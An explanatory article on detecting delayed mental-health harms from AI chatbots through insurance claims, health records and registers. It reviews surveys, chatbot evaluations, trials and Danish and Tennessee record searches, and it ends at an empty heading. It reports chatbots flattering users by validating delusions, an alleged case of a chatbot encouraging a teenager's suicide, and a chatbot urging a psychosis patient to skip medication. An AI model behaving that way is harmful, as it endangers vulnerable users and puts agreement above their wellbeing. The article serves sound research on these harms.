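# Using insurance claims and health records to detect delayed harms from AI chatbots

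## What are claims and health records, and why look in them for harm from chatbots?

Claims data are health insurers' records of the bills they receive from doctors, hospitals and pharmacies, which list visits, diagnoses, procedures and dispensed drugs. Electronic health records are care providers' own files on their patients, including clinicians' free-text notes. Neither is created for research, but both cover millions of people, often for years. Drug safety researchers search them for side effects that clinical trials were too small or too short to show.

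AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that hold a conversation in ordinary language, raise a similar problem. Many people talk to them about their moods and troubles, sometimes for months. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes some of the cases that have caused alarm, including a 16-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life, and a father of three who became convinced that he had discovered a threat to Canadian national security. Single cases cannot show how often such things happen, or whether they would have happened anyway. If chatbots do contribute to illness that appears weeks or years after the conversations (a delayed harm), some of the people who fall ill will eventually see a therapist or go to an emergency department, and those visits will leave records.

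### The chatbots and their users

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude respond on almost any subject, and their makers did not design them as a treatment. Companion chatbots, such as those on Character.AI, play a persona that users can grow attached to. Other companies sell chatbots specifically for mental health. Early ones such as Woebot and Wysa ran mainly on decision trees and fixed rules, according to *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026). Newer ones such as Dartmouth College's Therabot generate their replies. These categories can overlap, as with Replika, which most people would call a companion but which is also marketed as mental health support. They still matter in law, because Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee have banned AI systems designed for mental health treatment, Mills Rodrigo reports, and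 those bans do not cover ChatGPT.

But most conversations with chatbots about mental health seem to happen on ChatGPT. Of the 276 members of the Belgian public who told Bernaerts and colleagues that they had used a chatbot for their mental health, 87% had used ChatGPT and fewer than 3% had used Replika. Some people also start by asking for help with work emails and drift into seeking support. The founder of the Human Line Project, a Canadian group that collects chat logs from people who have had AI-linked delusions, told Mills Rodrigo that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis had begun with a search for therapy. People choose to send in those logs, so the percentage may not hold more widely, but it is a reason to study general-purpose chatbots as well as therapy products.

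Recent survey estimates of how many American adults use chatbots for emotional or mental health support differ by a factor of five. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted in February. About half used chatbots at all, and one in ten had turned to them for emotional support or advice, rising to one in five among adults under 30. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) puts use for companionship at 4%. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* summarises a George Mason University survey of 507 adults, in which 53.6% used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. "Managing stress" includes many uses that few people would describe as seeking emotional support.

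Estimates also depend on who is surveyed. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) found that 35% of 1,805 adults used AI for mental health concerns at least one day a week, but the sample came from a commercial online panel and included no one over 49, and the paper warns against treating the result as a national estimate. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought such help from it, as had almost half of the users in severe distress. If a third of Pew's chatbot users did the same, they would make up about 16% of American adults. The best figure for Americans aged 12 to 21 comes from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), which found that 19.2%, or some 8.2 million, had asked a chatbot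 for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The policy brief *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* cites estimates of 28% for Australia and 37% for the United Kingdom.

Several of the same researchers then measured how much of the disagreement could come from definitions alone. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection on how central mental health was, how far the user was seeking help, how clinical the vocabulary was, and how severe the distress was. Only 1,317 conversations (0.21%) met a strict definition, which required a real person explicitly asking for help with a psychological problem. A broad definition, which included any conversation that touched on mental health, captured 30,394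 (4.90%), about 23 times as many.

The broad figure of 4.90% is uncertain. When the researchers compared the model with human readers on 370 conversations, it wrongly flagged about 5% of those that did not concern mental health, and errors at that rate could by themselves produce a total close to 4.90%. The share of conversations also differs from the share of people. Someone who has 500 conversations with ChatGPT, one of them about a panic attack, counts fully in a survey like Pew's, but that conversation is only 0.2% of her log. For future counts, McBain and colleagues propose separate tiers for crisis conversations, clinically framed requests for help, and the much larger number of conversations about feelings and relationships. A researcher who wants to relate chatbot use to later illness has to make similar distinctions, because a harm confined to a small group of users would be hard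 to see in an average over everyone who ever mentioned their feelings.

### One patient, six months

Joanne, an invented patient, is 26, works at the front desk of a dental practice in Ohio and has health insurance through her employer. In January her doctor prescribes an antidepressant, and she fills the prescription using her insurance. From February she refills it with a discount card, which is cheaper. She also starts weekly therapy in February. After four sessions the therapist leaves the insurer's network, and Joanne pays cash for four more before giving up at the end of March. Meanwhile she has begun talking to a general chatbot at night about how she feels, and by April she is talking to it for three hours at a time. In May her brother takes her to an emergency department. She has hardly slept for four days and believes the chatbot has chosen her for a mission. In June she spends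 eleven days on a psychiatric ward and leaves with a first diagnosis of psychosis.

| Event | Claims data | Electronic health record | Emergency surveillance feed | National register, had she lived in Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy fill, January | Drug, quantity, date | The doctor's order, with no proof that she collected the drug | Nothing | Drug, quantity, date |
| Therapy visit, February | Diagnosis code, type of session, date | The therapist's notes, in the therapist's own system | Nothing | Usually nothing for a private therapist |
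| Emergency visit, May | Diagnosis and procedure codes | Full notes, perhaps with the brother's account of the chatbot | Chief complaint, diagnosis codes, age, location | Diagnosis, date |
| Admission, June | Diagnosis codes, length of stay | Daily notes, drugs given on the ward | Usually nothing | Diagnosis, dates |

With the claims alone, an analyst would see one month of an antidepressant, four therapy sessions and then nothing until May. Joanne would appear to have abandoned treatment in February, when in fact she kept taking the drug and stayed in therapy for another month. *Real-World Data* (2024), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for companies that rely on such records, describes both gaps. Drugs bought through discount programs may generate no claim, and patients who want privacy, including those with mental health conditions, may pay for care themselves. This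 makes it harder to learn from claims whether chatbots lead people to drop treatment, because a switch to paying cash looks the same as stopping.

Claims cover only people with insurance, and only while they stay with the same insurer, but that still includes a very large number of people. FDA studies drug side effects through a network called Sentinel, whose members, mostly insurers and large care organisations, keep their own data, run FDA's analyses on them and return results without patients' identities. Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* says the network's great strength is that it can capture diagnoses and prescriptions wherever the patient received care, though it would still miss the sessions Joanne paid for in cash. In October 2025 the Sentinel Initiative counted 138.7 million people with medical and drug coverage whose data were still accumulating. Its whole archive held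 1.5 billion person-years of data from 405 million patients, an average of under four years each, which is short for studying a harm that takes years to develop. Some people are counted more than once because they changed insurers.

Claims data also lag, because insurers wait for bills to arrive and then correct them, and diagnoses can change along the way. In October 2025, Sentinel's data from Medicaid, the public insurance program for Americans on low incomes, stopped at 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. The Sentinel Initiative described its 2024 data as probably incomplete.

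Health records arrive faster than claims. SHADAC (2026), a health-data centre at the University of Minnesota, notes that systems which pool records from several providers can supply them in nearly real time. Health records also include uninsured patients, if those patients seek care. But they can miss care from other providers, so the hospital that admits Joanne may have nothing from her therapist or family doctor. Researchers like to have both kinds of data, for example when studying prescriptions. The health record contains the doctor's order, and a pharmacy claim is evidence that the patient collected the drug, though neither proves that the patient took it. Pharmacy claims also settle sooner than hospital claims because pharmacies bill at the counter.

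The quickest source is the emergency feed, which health departments use through the National Syndromic Surveillance Program to watch for outbreaks and other unusual patterns of illness. According to CDC's *About NSSP*, 85% of US emergency departments contribute. Joanne's visit would be available for analysis within 24 hours, whether or not she was insured. The feed would show a rise in visits like hers, but hospitals remove patients' identities before they send the data, so there is no easy way to connect her visit in May with her prescription in January.

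Denmark, Sweden and their neighbours keep national registers that avoid several of these problems. The registers cover nearly every resident, and a personal identity number lets researchers link records of hospital care, dispensed prescriptions and death for the same person over decades. If Joanne lived in Denmark, the registers would include her discounted refills, but they would omit most of her private therapy and much of what she told her family doctor. Researchers also receive periodic updates instead of a daily feed.

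American sources are particularly poor at recording deaths. If Joanne had died at home in May, her claims might have stopped, just as they would if she had changed jobs. The FDA lists death outside hospital among the events that claims and health records generally capture poorly. A study of suicide therefore needs record linkage, which joins records about the same person from separate sources, in this case claims or health records and death certificates.

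### From a record to a cause

Researchers would call Joanne's chatbot use the exposure (the thing whose effect they want to know) and her diagnosis of psychosis the outcome (the health event they count). Both need to be defined precisely. For a drug, FDA expects a study to state the dose, the frequency and duration of use, and the time before an effect could reasonably appear. The equivalent for Joanne would be which chatbot she used, for how many hours, about what and since when. For outcomes, FDA cautions that sudden events such as a stroke are more likely to be recorded than the worsening of an existing problem such as depression. Joanne's emergency visit is easy to find, but the records might not show her slow decline from February to April, the period that matters most for working out what came first.

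Suppose a state's emergency departments normally see 20 young adults a month with sudden delusions, and in May they see 35. This increase is a signal, meaning a pattern that suggests a possible harm and needs a proper test. The cause might be chatbots, a new street drug, or a change in how hospitals code diagnoses.

Comparing chatbot users with other people can mislead because the two groups differ from the start. Joanne, for example, was depressed before she first used a chatbot. Ueda and colleagues found that respondents who reported suicidal thoughts had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users of AI for mental health, after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. Heavy users would therefore probably show more self-harm than other people even if chatbots had no effect, a distortion called confounding. The illness may also have come first, with Joanne awake and typing at three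 in the morning because her psychosis had already begun (reverse causation). To say that the chatbot caused her illness is to say that without it she would not have fallen ill, or not at that time, or less badly. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened to her without the chatbot, so they look for groups of people similar enough to stand in for her. The more similar those people are, the more reliable the result.

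The central difficulty is that even that comparison requires knowing who used a chatbot, and health data contain hardly anything about chatbot use. To find new users of a drug in claims, FDA gives the example of looking for a prescription claim with none in the previous 365 days. No such rule is possible for a chatbot, because a conversation at home produces no bill, prescription or visit. A clinician learns of it only by asking or being told, and most users don't mention it. Among the young people surveyed by McBain and colleagues, 63.3% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. In a survey of Belgian students by Bernaerts and colleagues, 35 of the 42 who were or had been in therapy had not told their therapist about their chatbot use. The exact date of Joanne's January prescription is on file, but her months of nightly conversations might appear only as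 one sentence in an emergency doctor's note, and only because her brother was there to mention them.

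## What do tests of single conversations miss, and which later harms would leave a medical trace?

Most safety tests of chatbots involve no users, so they don't need to establish who used one. Researchers write the kind of message a distressed person might send, submit it and judge the reply. This is session-level evaluation, which tests a chatbot by its replies within one conversation or a short series of prompts. Compared with searching health records, a test takes days instead of years and can catch a bad reply before anyone is hurt. It also allows a fair comparison between products, since each receives the same messages.

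### One test from start to finish

In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT responds sensibly to someone who is losing touch with reality. They wrote 79 first-person statements that a person with psychosis might type, using the symptom categories of a standard clinical interview. Sixteen reflected delusional ideas, 17 suspicion or persecution, 15 grandiosity, 15 hallucinations and 16 disorganised communication. For each statement, they also wrote a control prompt with similar length, structure and content but no psychotic element.

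*ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) describes a test run on 28 and 29 August 2025. Researchers gave all 158 prompts, once each and in separate sessions, to three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying customers; GPT-4o, the previous default; and the free version that anyone could use without an account. Two clinicians rated the 474 replies as completely appropriate (0), somewhat appropriate (1) or completely inappropriate (2). They did not know which version had produced a reply, although they could usually have told from the prompt whether it was a psychotic message or a control. When their ratings differed, the researchers took the midpoint and rounded down, which favoured the chatbot because a 1 and a 2 became a 1.

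ChatGPT still did badly. In an analysis of all three versions together, the odds of a worse rating were about 26 times as high for psychotic prompts as for controls with the free version (95% confidence interval 12 to 54), and about 8.5 times as high with GPT-5 Auto. When Shen and colleagues analysed each version separately, the odds ratios were 43 for the free version, 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5 Auto. The intervals are wide, and Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the only meaningful difference was between the free and paid forms of GPT-5. In an exploratory analysis, grandiose and disorganised prompts got worse replies than delusional ones.

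The preprint's abstract reports the main result as "26 times more likely", which overstates it because 26 is an odds ratio. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. If 10% of the control replies fell short of completely appropriate, an odds ratio of 26 would put the figure for psychotic prompts at about 74%, or roughly seven times as likely. That would still be a poor result, and Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) quotes the researchers as calling the rate unacceptable by clinical or public health standards. They also acknowledged that OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by the time the paper appeared in March 2026.

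For the study of delayed harm, the more serious limit is that the experiment examined 474 replies rather than patients. It is good evidence that ChatGPT often mishandled psychotic messages in August 2025, but it can't show whether those replies affected anyone's health. Jutla thinks the results may understate the problem, because many of the reported cases of psychosis involved very long conversations, in which chatbots tend to perform worse.

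### What builds up over weeks

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) extend this into a general objection to how developers and researchers test chatbots for mental health risks. They argue that risk often builds up as a user drifts over days or weeks towards a delusion or a suicidal crisis, so a test that grades only the last reply misses most of it. Tests with several turns have tended to use five, though OpenAI published results from a 40-turn test in October 2025. By comparison, the Californian 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 had exchanged over 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs averaged more than 20,000 messages per person.

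Longer tests can detect some of what short tests miss, such as changes in the chatbot's behaviour as a conversation goes on. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) used scripted conversations of 12 turns and scored how far the chatbot challenged or amplified a delusion as each one progressed. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Each model replied to one of the user's messages after receiving the conversation up to that point, and another model judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours. With 350 earlier messages added to the history, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

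Newer models did better on some of these measures. GPT-5.4 showed delusion-linked behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, compared with about half for GPT-4o, but Moore and colleagues found no steady improvement across all models and behaviours. Their test always takes the user's next message from the original log, whatever the new model has just said, so it cannot show whether a better reply would have improved the rest of the conversation.

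*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) models that missing interaction as a feedback loop. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the chatbot learns to agree. A user with a paranoid idea receives confirmation, becomes more certain and writes more paranoid messages, which push the chatbot's replies further in the same direction. In 300 simulated conversations of ten turns, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing the user and another the chatbot, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This makes the loop plausible, but because both parties were software, the simulation doesn't show how quickly a person's beliefs change, or whether they change back by the next day.

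Longer tests can also miss harm that appears in the person's life rather than in the chatbot's replies. Morrin and colleagues point out that someone can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people without the chatbot ever producing an unsafe reply. Joanne, the invented patient from Ohio, might have received three hours of sensible and kind replies every night in April. An evaluator might have passed any one of those conversations, but Joanne would still have been awake at three in the morning. Dependence is also hard to see, because the hundredth conversation may look much like the first. Nor can a transcript show that a user later stopped taking her tablets, or put off seeing a doctor because she already felt listened to.

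Clinicians also can't reliably judge a person's state of mind from text. Two people can write almost the same words when one is calm and the other is close to a crisis, and some of the patients at highest risk say very little. Morrin and colleagues therefore want clinicians to report suspected episodes and consenting patients to donate their transcripts. Researchers would ideally link these reports and transcripts to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm in health records. Morrin and colleagues still consider tests of single replies essential for immediate dangers, such as a request for a method of suicide. Their evidence for slow harm comes largely from individual cases and simulations, which justifies collecting data on outcomes but is a poor basis for estimating how common the harm is.

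### The longest trials

Randomised trials follow real people and assign the chatbot by chance, so the groups should start with similar levels of distress. Researchers would have less need for health records if trials ran for years with enough participants, but most run for a few weeks. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* describes a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) of 18 trials with 3,477 participants. Seven of the trials lasted four weeks, and the longest course of treatment lasted 16 weeks. On average, the chatbots modestly reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* (Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis, also of 18 trials, that found short-term improvements but no substantial effect at three months.

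A much longer trial, which finished in December 2025, enrolled 400 pregnant people and new parents from racial and ethnic minority groups (Gallagher, 2026, *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*). Half received Rosie, a maternal health chatbot, and half joined a monthly children's book club. After 12 months, the groups differed by 0.10 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 0.23 points on a 27-point depression scale, so there was no sign of benefit or harm. The chatbot group reported 20% more emergency visits, but the confidence interval ran from 17% fewer to 74% more.

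The Rosie trial relied on participants' own reports for every outcome, including those emergency visits, which insurance claims could have counted independently. Its participants were mostly well, with median scores of 2 for anxiety and 3 for depression at the start. The researchers paid chatbot users 50 cents a question up to $45, enough for 90 questions over the year, which Joanne could ask in two or three nights.

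The other trials had heavier use or more distressed participants, but followed them for less time. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes one that assigned 995 university students to 12 weeks of conversational AI, 12 weeks of group therapy or a waiting list. The AI group used the platform for an average of 83 minutes a week. Three months after treatment ended, their anxiety scores were still about two points lower than those of the waiting-list group. Distress rose briefly in 4 of the 336 people given the AI and 5 of the 331 given group therapy, and the researchers reported no serious adverse events. Gallagher also describes an earlier trial of Therabot, which followed 210 adults with clinically significant symptoms or a high risk of an eating disorder for eight weeks in all. They received either the chatbot for four weeks or a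 place on a waiting list. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it.

Trials of AI companionship have looked more directly at dependence, with mixed results. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials with 3,534 participants that varied how strongly an AI model sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, how much people wanted to continue began to diverge from how much they enjoyed the conversations, a pattern researchers associate with dependence, and their psychosocial health did not noticeably improve. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving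 Targets* (2026), and at a follow-up four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

On average, people given a chatbot did no worse on measures of mental health than people without one. This is fairly reassuring about moderate use over a few months, but it is weak evidence about people who talk to a general-purpose chatbot for hours every night without a researcher checking on them. Trials with a few hundred participants are also too small to detect anything as rare as a first episode of psychosis.

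### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI can observe far more people than any trial. In October 2025, its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations that showed signs of suicide planning. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million users a week.

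These numbers are alarming, but they are based only on what people typed. An automated system that flags a message about secret surveillance cannot examine the person who wrote it. She may have had schizophrenia for 20 years, be writing a novel, or be quoting a brother she is worried about. A psychiatrist making a diagnosis would ask how long the belief had lasted, whether drugs or another illness could explain it, and how the person was managing at home and at work.

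Small error rates also matter a great deal when the condition being counted is so rare. If a system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 (the true rate could be lower or higher), it would produce 400,000 false flags among 800 million people, enough to account for most of the psychosis and mania estimate. It would also miss people who are seriously ill but keep their delusions to themselves.

Even a perfectly accurate flag would cover only one week, so it would not show whether the person was already ill before using ChatGPT, later went to hospital, or recovered. Adding up the weekly totals would not give a yearly total, because many people may be counted in more than one week. It is also impossible to tell whether 0.07% is high without a comparable figure for people who do not use ChatGPT. Still, the estimates show that many people in apparent danger are talking to a chatbot, so it is worth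 finding out what happens to them afterward.

### From a harm to a code

A harm appears in health data only after it leads to contact with a doctor, hospital or pharmacy, and most cases of dependence and lost sleep never do. ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, has no code for dependence on a chatbot or for AI-associated psychosis, meaning psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use. Researchers therefore have to look for ordinary diagnoses and events. The table uses codes from the American version, ICD-10-CM. The delays it lists are rough expectations based on how these problems usually reach the health system, not measurements in chatbot users.

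| Harm | Trace in the records | Likely delay after the conversations | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychosis or mania | Diagnosis in F20–F29 (psychosis) or F30–F31 (mania and bipolar disorder) | Weeks to more than a year | An old illness can look new after a change of insurer |
| Self-harm | Emergency visit or admission with X71–X83, T14.91 or an intentional poisoning code | Hours to months | Staff may record an accident, and many people never seek care |
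| Illness that needs an antipsychotic | First pharmacy claim for one, with none in the previous year | Usually days or weeks after a diagnosis | Doctors also prescribe these drugs for other problems, including poor sleep |
| Stopped medication | Refill gap | One to three months, once the supply runs out | Cash purchases look like gaps, and patients may not take what they collect |
| Eating disorder | Diagnosis in F50 | Months to years | Many people go undiagnosed |
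| Postponed care | First mental health contact takes place in an emergency department | Months to years | Earlier care paid for in cash is missing, and local services may simply be scarce |

One illness can appear in several rows. For example, Joanne's diagnosis and the antipsychotic she was prescribed when she left the ward come from the same illness, so an analyst must count them only once. Her emergency visit would not count as postponed care, because her claims already show therapy sessions in February.

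Codes also contain errors. Recording someone as ill when they are not, or the reverse, is called misclassification. Researchers measure it by comparing codes with the full clinical notes to find what share of people with a code had the condition, and what share of people with the condition received the code. For self-harm, a single character can separate an intentional overdose of acetaminophen (paracetamol), coded T39.1X2A, from an accidental one, coded T39.1X1A. The choice depends on what the patient said and what the doctor wrote down.

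In *Accuracy of ICD-10-CM encounter diagnoses from health records for identifying self-harm events*, Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) compared diagnosis codes with clinical notes for patients in seven American health systems who had previously reported frequent suicidal thoughts. They found confirmation of self-harm in the notes for 254 of the 285 events coded as self-harm (89%). They also found self-harm described in the notes for 24 of 302 injuries and poisonings coded as accidents, 24 of 85 coded as undetermined, and 48 of 438 injuries with no stated intent. A search for self-harm codes alone would have missed these 96 events. The proportions would probably differ among patients with no known history of suicidal thoughts.

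Schizophrenia diagnoses seem to be about as trustworthy when they come from psychiatric services. *Reliability of clinical ICD-10 schizophrenia diagnoses* (Jakobsen et al., 2005) re-examined 100 Danish patients with a history of psychosis and found that close to nine in ten of the clinicians' schizophrenia diagnoses met the formal criteria. A sudden first episode like Joanne's is harder to identify, because it is more likely to be coded as F23 (a brief psychotic disorder) or F29 (unspecified psychosis), and the diagnosis may change over the following year. If she had also been smoking cannabis, the hospital might use a code from F12, which is outside the psychosis range. Searching only for F20 (schizophrenia) would therefore miss many of the episodes that people worry about most, but a broader search would include more people who were never psychotic.

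### Sixty days of tablets in ninety

No reliable code shows that a patient has stopped a medication, so researchers infer it from the dates of pharmacy fills. Suppose a patient who takes one tablet a day collects 30 tablets on day 1 and another 30 on day 46, and the analyst follows him for 90 days. The tablets cover days 1 to 30 and days 46 to 75, which is 60 of the 90 days, or 67%. Many studies treat anything below 80% as poor adherence. A patient who collected 60 tablets on day 1 and never came back would also score 67%, although he may have stopped treatment for good, so the dates of the gaps matter as well as the total. Joanne's claims show a single 30-day fill, so she would score 33% for her first 90 days on the antidepressant, even though she took every tablet.

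The opposite error may be more common among patients whose families look after their medicines. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. A first-episode psychosis clinic prescribed the antipsychotic paliperidone as a daily tablet, and his parents helped him through the first two weeks. After six weeks he had barely improved. A peer-support worker he trusted learned that he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot had repeatedly agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and had encouraged him to skip doses.

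The clinicians moved him to a long-acting injection, taught him how chatbots work, and agreed with him on limits to his chatbot use. His delusions weakened over about three months. The clinicians think missed doses probably contributed to the tablets' failure, and mention his lack of insight into his illness as another possible reason. Since the drug's form, his chatbot use and his social support all changed at around the same time, the case cannot show how much each mattered.

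The report gives no refill data, but his claims might mislead an analyst. If his parents collected each prescription on time, his coverage would have been 100% while he was skipping doses. After the switch to monthly injections, the pharmacy claims for tablets would stop, and an analyst who counted only those would conclude that he had abandoned treatment just as he began to receive it reliably. Including the clinic's bills for the injections would correct that mistake, but only the clinical notes could reveal the earlier skipped doses.

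### Benefits that leave traces

Chatbot use could also move every trace in the table in the other direction. A chatbot that calms someone during a panic attack may spare her a trip to an emergency department. A user it persuades that his symptoms need attention may first seek care at an ordinary appointment instead of in a crisis, and a reminder to take tablets could shorten the gaps between his prescription refills. The improvements in the student and Therabot trials make some benefit of this kind plausible, although neither result shows that fewer people went to hospital.

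It isn't always obvious whether a rise or fall in an outcome is good. A fall in therapy visits could mean that people have recovered or that they have replaced their therapist with ChatGPT. A rise in diagnoses could mean more illness, or more people getting help for an illness they already had. In the Rosie trial, among participants who were pregnant when they enrolled, the chatbot group reported 40% more pregnancy complications. The researchers suggested that using the chatbot might have made people more aware of their symptoms, but also allowed for chance and differences in reporting. Examining several outcomes together helps. If first appointments rise and emergency visits for self-harm fall, earlier care is a reasonable explanation. Recovery is a much less plausible explanation for a fall in therapy visits if admissions rise at the same time.

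## What have searches of patient records found so far?

As of early December 2026, no published study has used insurance claims to look for effects of chatbot use. The evidence from health data comes from clinical notes. Researchers search the notes for words such as "ChatGPT" and then read the matches. Two large searches, one in Denmark and one in Tennessee, have found a total of 66 patients whose chatbot use may have made them worse. These cases show that psychiatrists are seeing such patients, but they are little help in estimating how many there are.

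### Ten million Danish notes

The Danish search covered the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which provide hospital, outpatient and emergency care to a population of about 1.4 million. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (2026), included every patient with at least one contact between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025, which gave them 53,974 patients and 10,712,856 notes. Earlier studies used the same method to examine how the COVID-19 pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine affected psychiatric patients.

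The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each, such as "chatbox", "chatpot" and "ChatJPT", which they got from ChatGPT. The published list has 22 terms, but "ChatGBT" appears twice, so only 21 are distinct. The researchers left out other products because they had the impression that Danes use "ChatGPT" as a general word for chatbots. The search would have missed a note that a patient "talks to an AI at night", or one that mentioned only Replika.

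The search matched 181 notes, about one in 59,000, from 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and judged whether the chatbot might have contributed to the patient's symptoms. Their instructions gave examples, such as a chatbot that stimulated a delusion or became its subject, compulsive checking, calorie counting in an eating disorder, and questions about methods of suicide. They discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus, and labeled each case by its main type of symptom in the same way.

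The researchers found possible harm in 38 patients. Delusions were the main problem for 11, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for 6, and an eating disorder for 5. The other 16 fell into seven smaller groups, including mania, depression and obsessions. The researchers withheld the exact sizes of these groups to protect patients' identities.

The threshold for "possible harm" was low. A patient who asked ChatGPT about methods of suicide would count, although he was presumably already suicidal. A patient with delusions about ChatGPT would also count, although he might have had delusions about his television if chatbots did not exist. The people reading the records also knew what they were looking for, and had no comparison group of similar patients who did not use chatbots.

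The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. The counts of 38 cases of harm and 32 of constructive use don't show that harm and benefit are roughly in balance. A psychiatrist is more likely to write down that a chatbot confirmed her patient's belief that he was being followed than that it helped him get to sleep. Anyone who did well enough with a chatbot to stay out of psychiatric care would also be missing from these files.

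Olsen and colleagues warn against reading 38 out of 53,974 patients (0.07%) as an incidence rate, which is the number of new cases among the people at risk over a given period. They point out that clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and that the search terms were narrow. The 38 are therefore only the patients whose clinician happened to learn about the chatbot and mentioned it in words that the search could find. The 53,974 also include an unknown number of people who never used a chatbot.

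Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, told Aarhus University's *New research* that the study had found only "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that many cases went unrecorded, but because the study's threshold was low, some of the 38 patients it counted may not have been harmed. He also thinks enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Treating them as risky may be a sensible precaution, but the patient notes do not establish that they are, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot.

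### Twenty-eight patients in Tennessee

The American search began after clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, according to *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026). For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched 578,058 records from 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. The records ran from 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, to 15 April 2026. The researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and removed incidental matches by hand, which left 187 encounters with 73 patients.

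Two raters sorted the 73 patients into three groups. Seventeen had neutral interactions, such as asking ChatGPT for recipes. Another 28 had delusions that involved AI, but their notes did not mention chatbot use. The remaining 28 had what the researchers call AI psychosis, meaning that chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. The raters agreed on 86.1% of their classifications, and a colleague decided the rest. They would have agreed about 35% of the time if they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions. The higher agreement shows that they read the notes consistently, but not that the notes were correct about what the chatbot had done.

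Two raters then judged the chatbot's role for each of the 28 patients with AI psychosis. They used four categories from a paper by the psychiatrist John Torous and two colleagues, which Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) describes.

| Category | The chatbot's suspected part | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | It set off new symptoms in someone who had been healthy | 3 |
| Amplifier | It worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
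| Co-author | It developed a harmful story with the user over repeated exchanges | 0 |
| Object | It became the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| None of these | | 1 |

The categories can be hard to tell apart in practice because one patient may fit several. Joanne, the dental receptionist from Ohio, had never been psychotic before she used a chatbot, which suggests that the chatbot was a catalyst. If it agreed with her first strange ideas, it was an amplifier. If the mission took shape over weeks of nightly conversation, it was a co-author. It was also the object of her belief, because she thought the chatbot had chosen her. A rater with only the emergency doctor's note would know about her belief and perhaps the hours she spent typing, but not whether she or the chatbot had first suggested the mission.

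The count of zero co-authors is hard to interpret because clinical notes summarise what a patient believes and seldom reproduce the conversations in which the belief developed. A search of notes would therefore find few co-authors even if they were common. The 18 amplifiers are somewhat better evidence, because a clinician can often establish from the patient or a relative that some symptoms came first. But relatives don't always notice when an illness begins, and a patient may date it wrongly.

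### First episodes

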